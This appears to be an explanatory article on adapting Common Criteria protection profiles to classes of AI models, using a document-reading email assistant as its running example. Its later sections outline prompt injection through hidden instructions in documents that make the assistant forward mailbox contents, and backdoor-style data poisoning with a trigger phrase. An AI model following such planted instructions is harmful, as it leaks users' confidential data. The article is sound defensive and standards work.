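# Protection profiles for classes of AI models

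## How Common Criteria and protection profiles work

Common Criteria is the international standard for evaluating the security of IT products such as firewalls, smart cards and operating systems. The standards bodies ISO and IEC publish it as ISO/IEC 15408, with a companion manual for evaluators, ISO/IEC 18045. A protection profile is a document written under this standard for a whole type of product. It sets out the threats those products face, what each product must do about them, and what evidence the developer must provide. A group of agencies and firms can write one profile for firewalls, and any number of developers can then have their firewalls evaluated against it. It is an open question whether profiles could work the same way for products built on AI models, particularly as many developers keep a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) private.

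In 1983 the US Department of Defense published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book. It ranked computer systems in classes from D up to A1. Each class paired a set of security features with an amount of checking, so a buyer who wanted more checking also had to take more features. France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom published joint criteria, ITSEC, at the start of the 1990s. Under ITSEC, the developer stated what the product was meant to do, and evaluators separately graded how far the evidence supported that claim. Canada had its own criteria. A firm selling in all these countries could face several evaluations of one product, so the governments merged their criteria into Common Criteria. Version 1.0 appeared in 1996, and ISO adopted the standard in 1999. Common Criteria kept ITSEC's separation of what a product does from how thoroughly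 it has been checked, which explains much of its structure today.

ISO/IEC published a new edition of the standard in May 2026. The foreword of *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026) lists modest changes to Part 1, which sets out the general model: updated terminology, tidier rules for some kinds of claim, and corrections. Common Criteria (2022) was a larger revision, the first since 2017. In March 2026, the participating governments still listed the 2022 text as current in Common Criteria's *Publications*. Until the end of 2027, they will accept claims under that text that are based on profiles written for the previous version.

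### Who does what

A developer who wants a certificate chooses a product, fixes its version and configuration, writes down what it is supposed to do, and assembles the evidence. In Common Criteria, the target of evaluation is the thing being examined. It can be part of a product, such as the cryptographic co-processor on a chip, as long as nobody presents the result as an evaluation of the whole product.

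A licensed laboratory does the examination, usually at the developer's expense. Its evaluators read the documents, run tests, look for vulnerabilities, and write a technical report with a pass or fail verdict. The report goes to a national certification body (in Germany, the Federal Office for Information Security), which supervises the laboratories and issues the certificate.

Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, member countries accept one another's certificates, up to a limit that depends on the depth of the evaluation. This makes a certificate worth much more to the developer. In January 2026, the Common Criteria website listed 36 members: 18 that issue certificates, including the United States, France, Germany, India and Japan, and 18 that only accept them. Common Criteria's *News and Events* records that Qatar began issuing certificates as a member in 2023, and that the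 United Kingdom stopped in 2019, when its National Cyber Security Centre cited limited demand for certification. Certificates stay on the arrangement's list of certified products for five years and then move to an archive.

### From a threat to a test

The core of a profile begins with a security problem definition, which can contain threats, organisational security policies and assumptions. In Common Criteria, a threat is an adverse action by a threat agent on an asset, which is anything its owner values. The agent may be a hacker, a careless user, a computer process or an accident. An organisational security policy is a rule that the product or its surroundings must enforce, such as a requirement that all government products follow the national encryption standard. Assumptions concern the surroundings, for example that the machine stands in a locked room or that its users have had training.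 Evaluators accept assumptions as true without testing them, so a profile may not assume anything about the behaviour of the product itself, which the evaluation has to establish.

The standard treats the problem definition, including the threats it lists, as an axiom. How to derive that definition is out of scope, though a note recommends spending serious effort there because the usefulness of the results depends on it. No later step checks for threats the definition has missed. The standard is mainly meant for protecting assets from unauthorised disclosure, modification and loss of use. It may be applied to other things, but there is no claim that it works for them, and the text includes a caution that unsuitable methods or irrelevant properties can produce "meaningless evaluation results". A profile that covers harmful advice from a chatbot, for example, is already at the edge of the standard's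 intended use.

Firewalls illustrate the rest of the chain. A stateful traffic filter firewall passes or drops packets according to rules, and tracks which connections are open. *PP-Module for Stateful Traffic Filter Firewalls* (2026) covers this type of product. It comes from the Network international Technical Community (ND-iTC), whose members are from industry, government agencies, test laboratories and universities. One threat in the previous version, 1.4e, falls under unauthorised disclosure of information, as ND-iTC notes in a later proposal to widen the document's scope. In outline, the agent is somebody on an outside network, and the assets are the machines on the inside network and the information they hold. The adverse action is to probe those machines, find out which services they offer, and get information that the owner didn't mean to disclose.

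The next link is the security objective, a short statement in ordinary language of part of the solution. Some objectives apply to the product and others to its surroundings. For the probing threat, an objective for the firewall would be that it lets a packet through only if the administrator's rules permit it. There should also be an objective for the surroundings that all traffic between the two networks goes through the firewall, because the firewall can't filter traffic that bypasses it on a second cable. Evaluators check only the product's objectives. The customer is responsible for meeting the others, and the evaluation assumes that they are met.

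If a product includes a third-party component and the evidence needed to evaluate it is unavailable, Common Criteria places the component outside the boundary of the evaluation and requires an objective for the product's surroundings stating that the component works as intended. This rule would apply to a developer who builds on another company's AI model and can get no evidence about it. The evaluators would then assume that the model, the most important part of the product, works as intended.

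Ordinary language is too loose to test against, so the authors translate the product's objectives into functional requirements. They draw these from a catalogue in Part 2 of the standard, which sorts them into classes, families, components and elements. For example, the class for identification and authentication contains a family on authenticating users. That family contains a component on unforgeable authentication, which includes an element against the use of copied credentials. Many catalogue entries have blanks to complete. Authors can fill in a parameter, choose from a list, add detail, or use the same entry several times, for example once for RSA signatures and again for AES encryption. Some entries also depend on others, which an author generally has to include as well, and this makes it harder to forget something.

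For firewalls, element FFW_RUL_EXT.1.2 requires that an administrator can define filtering rules over various fields in a network packet, such as the source and destination addresses. The letters EXT mark an extended requirement, which profile authors write themselves, in the catalogue's form, when the catalogue does not contain what they need. Even a firewall's central function needed an extended requirement, and a profile for AI models could use them too. The formal language can still be ambiguous. In June 2025, after the text had been in use for five years, ND-iTC (2025) had to address an ambiguity in this element about how finely the rules must be able to control the fields.

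Assurance requirements come from a separate catalogue in Part 3 and cover the evidence the developer supplies and what the evaluators do with it, rather than what the firewall does. They include design documents, user guides, control over versions and delivery, the developer's own tests, independent tests, and a search for vulnerabilities. A profile must include an explanation of why its assurance requirements were chosen, and they must fit the threats. Common Criteria gives the example of a mismatched profile that lists very capable attackers among its threats but requires little or no vulnerability analysis. For firewalls, ND-iTC (2026) publishes a companion document with the activities that evaluators carry out. A natural test of the rule-definition element is to set a rule on each field in turn, send packets that match it and packets that do not, and check which ones get through.

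A written rationale supports these links in two layers, one between the problem definition and the objectives and one between the product's objectives and the functional requirements. Each layer contains a tracing and a justification. In the first layer, the tracing shows that every threat, policy and assumption has at least one objective and that every objective corresponds to something in the problem definition. In the second, it shows the same for the product's objectives and the requirements. The justification argues that the items on one side suffice for the items on the other. For the firewall, the argument would be roughly that if administrators can write rules over addresses and the firewall enforces them, packets pass only by permission, and so, if no second cable bypasses the firewall, an outsider's probes never reach a machine that the rules shield.

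The outsider can still reach a web server that the rules deliberately expose. The standard allows for this because countering a threat can mean removing it, making it sufficiently less likely, or limiting the damage. Someone has to judge what is sufficient, since the tracing doesn't establish this. A shorter form of profile, which the 2022 edition calls direct rationale, omits the objectives for the product and maps the problem definition straight to the functional requirements.

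The evaluator's conclusion is conditional. If the product meets the functional and assurance requirements and its surroundings achieve their objectives, there are grounds for confidence that the product and its surroundings counter the listed threats, enforce the policies and uphold the assumptions.

### Profile, security target and certificate

People outside the field often confuse protection profiles with security targets. A profile describes a type of product and must not depend on any particular technical solution. The *Common Criteria* page from the Canadian government's Cyber Centre describes a profile as the baseline set of security requirements for a technology class, and recommends that system architects match their needs to an existing one. A security target describes a single product. The product's developer writes the target, fills in every blank, and may claim that the product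 conforms to one or more profiles. A target can also claim no profile, in which case the evaluation checks the product against the developer's own account of the problem.

In the final step, a national body issues a certificate confirming that a laboratory has evaluated one version of one product, in a particular configuration, against one security target. A buyer therefore needs to read the security target to find out what was claimed about a certified product. The Cyber Centre advises purchasers to treat certification as only one part of a risk assessment, alongside matters such as the vendor's reputation and country of origin. Laboratories can also evaluate a protection profile before any product claims to meet it, but they check only whether the document is sound and consistent.

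### Exact, strict and demonstrable conformance

How closely must a security target follow the profile that it claims? The authors of a profile have to specify one of three answers, which Common Criteria defines in these terms:

- **Exact conformance**: all the requirements in the target come from the profile, and the developer may add none.
- **Strict conformance**: the target contains everything in the profile and can contain more.
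- **Demonstrable conformance**: the target offers a solution to the profile's security problem that is equivalent to the profile's own or more restrictive.

Suppose a vendor's firewall also detects intrusions. Under exact conformance, the vendor has to leave intrusion detection out of the target. The product can still ship with that feature, but the certificate won't cover it. Under strict conformance, the vendor can add requirements for intrusion detection and have the laboratory examine them. Demonstrable conformance would suit a vendor who stops outside probing with a mechanism the profile doesn't anticipate, but the vendor would have to argue that the mechanism is at least as good as what the profile requires, and the evaluators would have to judge that argument.

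Exact conformance is the newest type of conformance. According to Common Criteria, the participating governments began a trial of it in 2017, and it entered the standard in 2022. It makes products easier to compare, because two firewalls that claim exact conformance to the same profile have gone through much the same tests. It also allows some flexibility, since a profile can contain optional requirements. Developers can ignore some of these, but others become compulsory if the product has the relevant function, so a vendor cannot include that function without having it evaluated.

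The choice between exact and demonstrable conformance would matter more for AI models than for firewalls. Exact conformance depends on the profile's writers knowing the right solution well enough to prescribe it for everyone. Demonstrable conformance leaves room for new defences but requires more argument in each case.

### Modules

Products of one type differ in their optional features, and writing a separate profile for every combination would soon become unmanageable. A module is a partial profile that adds requirements to a base profile, and a configuration is a named combination of a base profile with one or more modules. Common Criteria gives an example with two base profiles, for operating systems and for mobile devices, and two modules, for Bluetooth and for wireless network clients. Each base profile can be combined with either module or both, so these four documents allow six configurations.

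The firewall document is itself a module. It was a free-standing profile until November 2018, when it became an addition to the profile for network devices in general. That base profile covers what a firewall shares with routers and switches, and the module adds the filtering. Version 2.0 of the module, of 30 March 2026, goes with version 4.0 of the base, of 25 November 2025. ND-iTC's *Allowed-with list* names the only documents that a developer may use together with the firewall module.

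Since 2022, a configuration has also been able to require different depths of evidence for different parts of one product. The standard's example is electronic passports, which have two access control mechanisms that address different security problems. A product that combines a central language model with conventional software seems suited to the same approach, because evaluators could obtain kinds of evidence about the software that they might not be able to obtain about the model.

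### What the assurance levels measure

Part 5 of the standard offers ready-made packages of assurance requirements, so authors do not have to pick requirements one at a time. The best known packages are the seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7. Each level above EAL1 includes the requirements of the level below and adds to them.

| Level | Official name | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | A basic description of the product's interfaces, independent tests, a survey of publicly known weaknesses |
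| EAL2 | Structurally tested | An outline of the design, the developer's own test results, the evaluators' own vulnerability analysis |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Fuller test coverage, security controls at the development site |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | A detailed design down to individual modules, access to source code |
| EAL5 | Semiformally designed and tested | Design descriptions in a restricted notation with defined meanings, well-structured internals |
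| EAL6 | Semiformally verified design and tested | A formal model of the security policy, a more thorough structure and analysis |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | A mathematical specification and high-level design, with proof that they correspond |

From EAL2 upwards, the vulnerability analysis also assumes attackers of a given strength, called attack potential, which evaluators score in points. The assumed strength rises at the higher levels. Developers can add individual requirements to a package, and a plus sign usually marks the addition, as in "EAL4+". A common addition is a procedure for fixing flaws after release.

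The levels measure how much evidence supports the claims in a product's security target and how deeply evaluators have examined it, not how secure the product is. Common Criteria states explicitly that assurance requirements play no role in covering the security problem; objectives and functional requirements do that. For example, one firewall might have an EAL4 certificate for packet filtering alone, and another an EAL2 certificate for packet filtering, encrypted connections and protection of its logs. The first certificate gives better grounds for believing a narrower claim, but the two levels don't show which firewall would hold out longer against a given attacker. A product with almost no security functions could in principle reach a high level if its developer documented and proved them thoroughly enough.

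The levels also determine how much of a certificate other countries recognise. According to Common Criteria's *Certified Products*, members of the recognition arrangement recognise certificates up to EAL2, or up to EAL4 if the product conforms to a collaborative profile, which an international technical community has developed with the arrangement's endorsement. Other members treat a higher-level certificate without such a profile as EAL2, though the extra evidence may still matter to a buyer in the issuing country.

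Many newer profiles rely less on assurance levels and instead spell out what evaluators should do for each functional requirement, as ND-iTC does for firewalls. The 2022 edition of Common Criteria added a Part 4 with rules for writing such instructions. Two laboratories evaluating a firewall should therefore run much the same tests on the same element. This approach also moves much of the work from the evaluators to the profile's writers, who have to know in advance which tests would reveal a failure.

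## What counts as a class of AI models, and what exactly is evaluated

A protection profile is useful because one group does the analysis and everyone else reuses it. According to *SoK* (2026), a study of why Common Criteria evaluations fail, the American scheme has replaced assurance levels with exact conformance, so laboratories evaluate every product in a category against the same profile. This makes sense only if the products in a category are alike in the ways that matter to an evaluation.

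### The argument for reuse

The case for writing one profile for many products rests on four premises:

1. The members of the class have the same assets to protect and the same interfaces.
2. They face the same threats.
3. The same tests decide pass or fail for all of them.
4. All this stays true for as long as the profile is in use.

Firewalls nearly satisfy all four. Each one sits between two networks and receives packets in a standard format, and a source address has the same meaning in every firewall, so one test script works for all of them.

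A document assistant is a hosted language model that reads an employee's incoming documents, searches the mailbox and can send email. Two vendors' assistants have much the same assets, namely the contents of the mailbox and the power to send mail in the employee's name. Their interfaces are less alike. One might accept only plain text while the other also accepts scanned pages, where words inside an image can reach the model without passing through a text filter. Language is a bigger difficulty. The firewall module can list a packet's numbered fields, but a document has no field that separates the employee's wishes from what its author wrote, and the model reads both as one stretch of text. A profile can therefore name the channels into an assistant, but it can't list the possible inputs as neatly as it can for a firewall.

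Products used in the same way share some threats. For example, any assistant that reads strangers' documents may encounter instructions hidden in them. Other threats depend on how the developer made the model. *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026), an abstract for the International Common Criteria Conference, mentions data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with training data, and model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from the model. Inversion is a serious threat to a hospital that trained a model on patient records, but much less so to a developer who used only public web pages. The interface can also remove a threat, so two products with identical models could face different threats. *Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications* (2023) describes a privacy attack that fails if the application returns only the predicted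 label, even without any specific protection.

The premise about tests is the weakest. If a profile came with a published list of 500 malicious documents, a developer could train the assistant to ignore those 500 and still leave it vulnerable to others. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, suggests keeping test data out of training as one way to show that an evaluation is sound. Wording that works against one model may also fail against another, so a fixed list could make a model look safer than it is if nobody had written attacks for that model. The Code expects evaluators to adapt to the model they are testing, for example by prompt engineering and fine-tuning (further training on new examples), and to match the skill of the relevant misusers.

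A weaker version of the premise still holds. A profile could prescribe the same method of searching for attacks and the same pass mark for every product, and leave the choice of test inputs to the laboratory. Results would then be harder to compare, because two laboratories would no longer run much the same tests, and one might be better at finding attacks than the other.

Profiles change slowly. The ambiguity in the firewall text, for example, went unresolved for five years. The Common Criteria Users Forum (CCUF), a non-profit body with about 895 participants, connects the communities that write profiles with the governments and committees that run the standard. CCUF complained in its *Liaison Statement* (2026) that those communities, while moving to the 2022 edition, also had to work through a 263-page document of errata and interpretations. According to ICCC, the Rome programme included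 a talk subtitled "Because 2020 Was a While Ago" on updating the database profile.

Databases can probably wait six years for a revised profile, but a hosted assistant can gain a new tool in a week, and each tool is a new interface. In the abstract of his Rome talk, ICCC's *Rethinking the Common Criteria Certifications in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2026), Mirko Malacario of Italy's national cybersecurity agency asks whether it still makes sense to certify products in the same way, given the rise of agentic AI. For the assistant, the answer differs from one part of the profile to another. Mailboxes will need to stay confidential for the life of any profile, while attack methods and tools will change. Profile writers could keep the stable parts in a base profile and put each kind of tool in a module that they revise more often.

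### Four ways to draw a class

**By task or modality.** Profile writers could group models by what they do or by the kind of input they take, such as face recognition or speech transcription. This works for narrow models. A face recogniser receives a picture and returns a match or no match, so evaluators know what an error is. ISO/IEC 25959, a planned standard on rating attacks, began this way with image recognition. Grouping by task works badly for general-purpose language models, because the user chooses the task at the moment of use. The document assistant might use the same weights to summarise a contract, look for an old invoice and draft a refusal. A class such as "models that take in text and produce text" would include the assistant, but also a translation tool and a model that writes code, and these have little in common for an evaluator.

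**By capability.** A class could contain every model that can do some dangerous thing, such as find and exploit software vulnerabilities unaided. The EU's AI Act bases its strictest rules for general-purpose models on "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. Such a class suits concerns about misuse, but its membership can change even when the models don't. A model that finds no vulnerabilities when prompted directly might find some once somebody connects it to a debugger and lets it retry, and it would then join the class with the same weights. Under the Act's wording, a model could also drop out of the class because other developers had released better ones. Capability is not the main concern for the document assistant, since forwarding a confidential email to the wrong person takes no exceptional skill.

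Models can be grouped **by deployment**, usually into hosted models, which run on the developer's servers; open-weight models, which anyone can download; embedded models, which ship inside a device; and agents, which take actions through tools. This approach is closest to how Common Criteria groups ordinary products, because deployment largely determines who can reach which interface. Models are harder to classify when they are released in several ways. A developer may offer a model through a hosted service with input and output filters, and also publish the weights. Anyone who downloads the model can leave out the filters and fine-tune it, so a buyer can learn little about the downloaded version from evidence about the hosted one. The categories also overlap, since the document assistant is both hosted and an agent.

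A class can be defined by **training compute**. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations counts as having high-impact capabilities unless its developer shows otherwise. Developers can estimate this figure before training finishes, and nobody has to agree on a capability test. However, the threshold can miss distilled models, which are small models trained on the outputs of a large one. A distilled model can inherit much of the large model's ability and stay far below the threshold, unless the count includes the large model's training. Compute also has no connection to interfaces or assets, so a profile writer cannot derive any threats from it.

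A protection profile's class is best defined first by deployment, because threats and tests apply to particular interfaces. The definition then needs a narrower description of function, such as "hosted assistants that read documents from outsiders and can send messages in the user's name". Capability could be covered by optional requirements that become compulsory when a model passes a capability threshold. Compute is useful mainly for deciding which models to measure.

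### How much of the product to evaluate

A class determines which products a profile covers. The profile must also specify how much of each product belongs to the target of evaluation, because laboratories examine only what the security target claims for that part. An AI product has at least four possible boundaries. In the table below, "system prompt" means the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's input.

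| Boundary | What it includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Weights alone | The learned numbers and the architecture that uses them | Prompt, filters, tools, user accounts |
| Weights with system prompt and filters | The configured model and the software that screens its inputs and outputs | Tools, user accounts, serving software |
| Hosted service | The configured model, serving software, accounts, logs and the update process | What customers' own software does with the outputs |
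| Agent with its tools | The configured model, the software that carries out its actions, and permission checks | The systems at the far end of the tools, such as a mail server |

Weights do nothing until software runs them, and their behaviour varies with the prompt and with settings such as how much randomness the software allows in choosing words. Evaluators who assessed the weights alone, so that one result could serve every product that contains them, would still have to choose a configuration for their tests, and the behavioural results would apply to that configuration.

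The model, system prompt and filters together are a reasonable target for evaluating a chatbot that only answers questions. For the document assistant, this boundary excludes the software that controls whether an email is sent. If a hidden instruction causes the model to try to forward a contract to a stranger, the attack may do no harm when the sending tool requires the employee's approval for every new recipient, but the stranger will receive the contract when the tool sends whatever the model requests. Evaluators who examined only the model and its filters would give both products the same verdict.

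A hosted service raises a different problem, because the buyer never takes possession of the product. Ordinary software offers a precedent. Certification bodies, laboratories and vendors formed a technical community called Common Criteria in the Cloud (CCitC), which published its first guidance on cloud evaluations in February 2024. Drawing the evaluation boundary around the whole service can cover matters that evaluating only the model would miss, such as whether one customer can read another's documents. For agents, the boundary must also include the tools, which makes the target larger and gives the developer more parts to keep unchanged.

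The target of evaluation could also include training. *Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications* proposes three separate certification models, one of which covers the training process. Common Criteria can cover training without widening the target, because its assurance requirements already cover how a developer builds a product. Training records would then be evidence about the target.

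For the document assistant, the boundary should be the agent with its tools. It encloses:

- one version of the weights, with fixed settings for generating text;
- the system prompt and the input and output filters;
- the software that assembles the model's input and carries out its requests;
- the connectors for searching the mailbox and sending email, with their permission checks.

The evaluation does not cover the mail server, the company's sign-on system, the employee's computer, the data centre's hardware or the people who send documents. The profile therefore needs objectives for these surroundings, for instance that the sign-on system identifies the employee correctly.

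The vendor can include the weights in the boundary without handing them over to the evaluators, because the boundary determines what the claims cover, not what the evaluators can access. The security target could identify the weights by a cryptographic fingerprint, a short value computed from the file that changes if any of the numbers change. Evaluators would need separate proof that the servers run that file. The example also assumes that the vendor runs the model itself or has the model developer's cooperation. If the vendor rents a model and can get no evidence about it, the rule on third-party components would place the model outside the boundary, and evaluating the rest would have little value.

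### Work on AI profiles so far

The working group that maintains Common Criteria at ISO and IEC is studying these questions in two preliminary projects, which come before any decision to write a standard. One of them, PWI 25543, covers what can be a target of evaluation. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *Liaison Statement* (2025), the existing concept of an IT product on the customer's premises may not fit cloud services, processor designs sold as code, or AI. The group is considering a new definition of the target and a wider definition of "IT product". It extended the study by six months in March 2025, without changing its scope. A year later, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *Liaison Statement* (2026) announced another six-month extension, also with no change of scope.

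PWI 25240, on the evaluation of AI-based technology, began in April 2024 and has moved faster. The group uses it to start projects on AI-specific threats, security objectives and evaluation methods. It has led to two projects, ISO/IEC 25959 and ISO/IEC 26160. The second will add AI-specific notes to the evaluators' instructions. In 2025, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3 also settled an overlap with SC 42, the ISO and IEC committee for AI, and treated functional safety and legal compliance as out of scope. An AI profile built on this work could cover an assistant leaking the contents of a mailbox, but not, for example, whether a medical model's errors injure patients.

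Ilyes Azouani of the French laboratory CLR Labs was due to present a modular protection profile for machine learning systems in general at the Rome conference (28 September to 1 October 2026). ICCC's *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (2026) contrasts this profile with approaches that concentrate on attacking the model. CLR Labs evaluates the whole system, using vulnerability analysis and conventional penetration testing aimed at AI-specific assets. It takes these assets from the draft European standard prEN 18282.

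The CLR Labs approach is practical because laboratories already know how to do penetration testing, and much of it requires no access to weights. It should work well against someone who tries to steal the model file or tamper with the training data. For the document assistant, however, the hostile input may be a polite sentence in a PDF that breaks no software, and testers will find that weakness only if they also study how the model responds to language. A single profile for all machine-learning systems would also cover products as different as a spam filter and an email agent. These share few interfaces, so the modules would have to contain most of the useful requirements.

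ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, formed a working group with French laboratories and other organisations in 2025. ICCC's *French Proposal for Evaluating Products Integrating AI* (2026) explains that the group has produced generic methods based on Common Criteria, with some extensions, and intends to seek international approval. The methods concern products that contain an AI model, so ANSSI, like CLR Labs, starts from the surrounding product. They target no specific use case or evaluation level, so a protection profile would still have to settle which threats matter and how much evidence is enough.

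Neither abstract reports a certified profile or a certified product. AI has no established community of profile writers either. In March 2026, CCUF listed technical communities for nine areas: application software, biometrics, databases, dedicated security components, drive encryption, printers and copiers, networks, USB devices and the cloud. AI appeared only on the agenda of an April workshop, as a possible area for a new community. By September, CCUF (2026) had scheduled a one-hour session on Common Criteria evaluations for AI.

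### What happens to a certificate after a change

A certificate covers one version and configuration, so on a strict reading any change inside the boundary creates an uncertified product. Ordinary software has the same problem. Under the standard procedure, the developer describes the change and its effects to the certification body, which then either extends the certificate or, if the change is major, requires a new evaluation. The ICCC (2025) programme for October included a talk on delta evaluation, which limits the work to what has changed, and another on continuous assurance. The 2026 programme had a session on practical experience with ISO 9569, a method for handling patches.

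These methods depend on tracing a change to the parts it can affect. If a firewall developer replaces the log viewer, evaluators can compare the source code and confirm that the filtering module is unchanged. They can't do the same for a fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning can alter numbers throughout the model and nobody can reliably tell from those numbers which behaviours have changed. A company might fine-tune the document assistant to write in its house style and accidentally make it more likely to follow instructions inside documents. The fine-tuned assistant should therefore count as a new target, and all its behavioural tests should be repeated. Evidence about unchanged parts, such as the sign-on interface and the permission checks, could be reused.

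A change to the system prompt is easy to see, because the prompt is ordinary text, but its effect is hard to predict. Deleting the sentence that forbids the assistant to follow instructions in documents clearly matters for security, while adding a line about tone probably doesn't, though only testing can show that. A language model has no mechanism that guarantees it will follow its prompt. A firewall has a mechanism that enforces whatever filtering rules an administrator writes, and because evaluators have checked that mechanism, administrators can change the rules without invalidating the certificate. For a language model, the profile could instead lock the security instructions and let customers edit a separate part of the prompt. The laboratory would then test a range of customer texts, including careless ones.

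Silent updates are worse for buyers, because the operator of a hosted assistant can replace the weights and keep the product's name. The old certificate may stay on the public list for years, still accurate about a version that customers can no longer use. A profile could require the service to report its exact version and to keep the certified version available for a stated period. These requirements would help if the operator is honest. An operator who misreports the version is much harder to catch, because a customer with only query access sees outputs that vary even when the version hasn't changed.

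### When evidence on one model may serve for another

Repeating a full evaluation after every change would be expensive, so developers will want to reuse earlier results. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* contains an explicit rule for this. The European Commission says the chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models, but its logic is useful more widely. The Code treats variants with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards as versions of one model. For comparisons, however, "model" means a single version, so developers can apply the rule to an update as well as to a new release.

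The comparison begins with a safe reference model. It applies to one systemic risk at a time, such as help with biological weapons or large-scale cyberattacks. A model can be the reference if it meets three conditions:

- It was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or it has been through the full process of risk assessment and mitigation with an acceptable result, and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
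- The developer has sufficient visibility into its architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

A second model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three conditions. First, the developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about. Second, the model scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant light-weight benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially raise the risk. Third, there are no known differences that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and no other reasonable grounds to think it has increased. Developers must leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement error and for gaps in their information about the reference model.

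A model that passes is exempt from independent external evaluation for that risk, and its developer does not have to publish a summary of its report. If the reference later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to complete the steps it skipped.

This goes further than a protection profile, under which products face the same requirements but each has to produce its own results. The Code lets one model's results stand in for another's, but the reference model must have completed the full process itself, unless it was already on the market in July 2025. A developer therefore can't justify a third model by comparing it with a second that skipped part of the process. Without this rule, small differences between successive models could add up to a large one without anyone checking.

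The exception for older models is a weakness because it lets a model qualify without going through the Code's full assessment. The developer also makes the comparison itself, and if the comparison succeeds, outside evaluators who might have disagreed are no longer involved.

A profile for document assistants could not adopt the benchmark test unchanged. A lower capability score is reasonable evidence of lower risk for misuse such as weapons development, but it can be misleading for a document assistant. A smaller, cheaper model might score lower on every capability benchmark and still obey hidden instructions twice as often. The Code's last test would catch this only if somebody knew about the difference. A profile should require comparing the two versions on attacks against the assistant itself, with the same tools and permissions.

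Outside evaluators could run that comparison with query access to both versions, but they would find it harder to confirm that there are no other relevant differences. The Code assumes that a developer has sufficient visibility into its own models, and into other models for which it has all the information a full assessment needs, including the weights. Evaluators without that information would have to rely on the developer's account of what had changed.

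## Threats, assumptions and security objectives for a model class

After the writers of a profile decide what the evaluation covers, they list the threats the product must deal with. If they miss a threat, no later step of the evaluation will catch it.

### Writing a threat in Common Criteria form

Prompt injection means feeding a language model instructions that its operator did not intend. In a protection profile, it is only part of a threat because it names a technique. Common Criteria also requires a threat agent and an asset, and the adverse action must affect a property that gives the asset its value, such as secrecy. Profile writers can also describe the agent's expertise, resources, opportunity and motivation. One of the standard's examples is a hacker with substantial expertise and standard equipment who is paid to remotely copy confidential files from a company network.

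The full threat for the document assistant would be roughly that an outsider who can email the employee, but has no account with the company, sends a document containing instructions, and the assistant follows them and forwards confidential messages to the outsider. The threat agent is the outsider, the asset is the contents of the mailbox, and the adverse action is getting the assistant to send them out.

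The long version is more useful than the label because it shows several places where a defence could go. A filter could block the document, the model could ignore the instructions, or the mail connector could block the outgoing message. The long version also limits the claim to a particular agent and opportunity. Someone who has stolen the employee's password is a different agent with a much better opportunity, and needs a separate entry.

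### The main attacks on AI models

Profile writers can start from published lists of attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) offers a taxonomy meant to give other standards a common language. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes it as NIST AI 100-2, with the latest edition dated March 2025. It divides attacks by the type of system, predictive or generative, and then by the attacker's aim: to damage availability, integrity or privacy, to misuse the model, or to attack its supply chain.

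*Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, criticises this arrangement for its overlaps. For example, tampering with a model's parameters has three separate NIST identifiers. The guide sorts attacks by technique into eleven types. ANSSI's *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), which agencies from 18 other countries co-signed, has only three categories of AI-specific attack: poisoning, extraction and evasion. It adds five broader scenarios, including a break-in at the company that hosts the model.

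The table puts six main threats into the form that a profile needs.

| Threat | Who acts | Adverse action | Asset | Term in Kiribuchi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading inputs | Anyone who can supply an input | Alters the input so that the model misjudges it | Correctness of the output | Evasion |
| Hostile instructions in documents | The author of something the model reads | Writes instructions that the model follows | Data and tools within the model's reach | Prompt injection |
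| Poisoned training data or components | A supplier, or someone who has broken into one | Plants a behaviour before release | Integrity of the model | Data poisoning, model poisoning |
| Extraction of training data | A user with query access | Infers or reconstructs training records from outputs | Confidentiality of those records | Training data-related information gathering |
| Theft of weights | A user, or an intruder on the servers | Rebuilds the model from its answers, or copies the file | Confidentiality of the model | Model extraction |
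| Exhaustion of resources | A user or the author of a document | Sends inputs that take unusually long to process | Availability and computing budget | Energy-latency |

Neither way of sorting fits a profile exactly. With the NIST arrangement, a writer may list one attack several times because it can serve several aims. The Japanese guide has the opposite problem, since its single entry for prompt injection corresponds to six NIST entries, including leaking information from user interactions and compromising connected resources. In the document assistant, the first exposes the mailbox and the second misuses the ability to send email, so they need different defences. A sensible compromise is to take the technique from the Japanese guide and write one threat for each asset it endangers.

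Theft of weights also covers two different kinds of attacker. A customer can train an imitation on the model's answers with only an account and enough time to collect them. An intruder who copies the file has to break into the servers, and existing requirements for access control and encryption already deal with ordinary break-ins of this kind.

Poisoning is harder to test for. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020) describes a traffic-sign model that reads a stop sign as a speed limit of 100 whenever the sign has a yellow sticky note on it. The model reads ordinary signs correctly, so the usual test data would not reveal the problem. Similarly, a poisoned document assistant could behave normally until a particular phrase appeared in an email. ANSSI notes that poisoning takes significant effort, because developers' practices have tended to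 make models more resilient to it. For assurance against poisoning, an evaluator would need evidence about the training data and suppliers as well as tests of the finished product.

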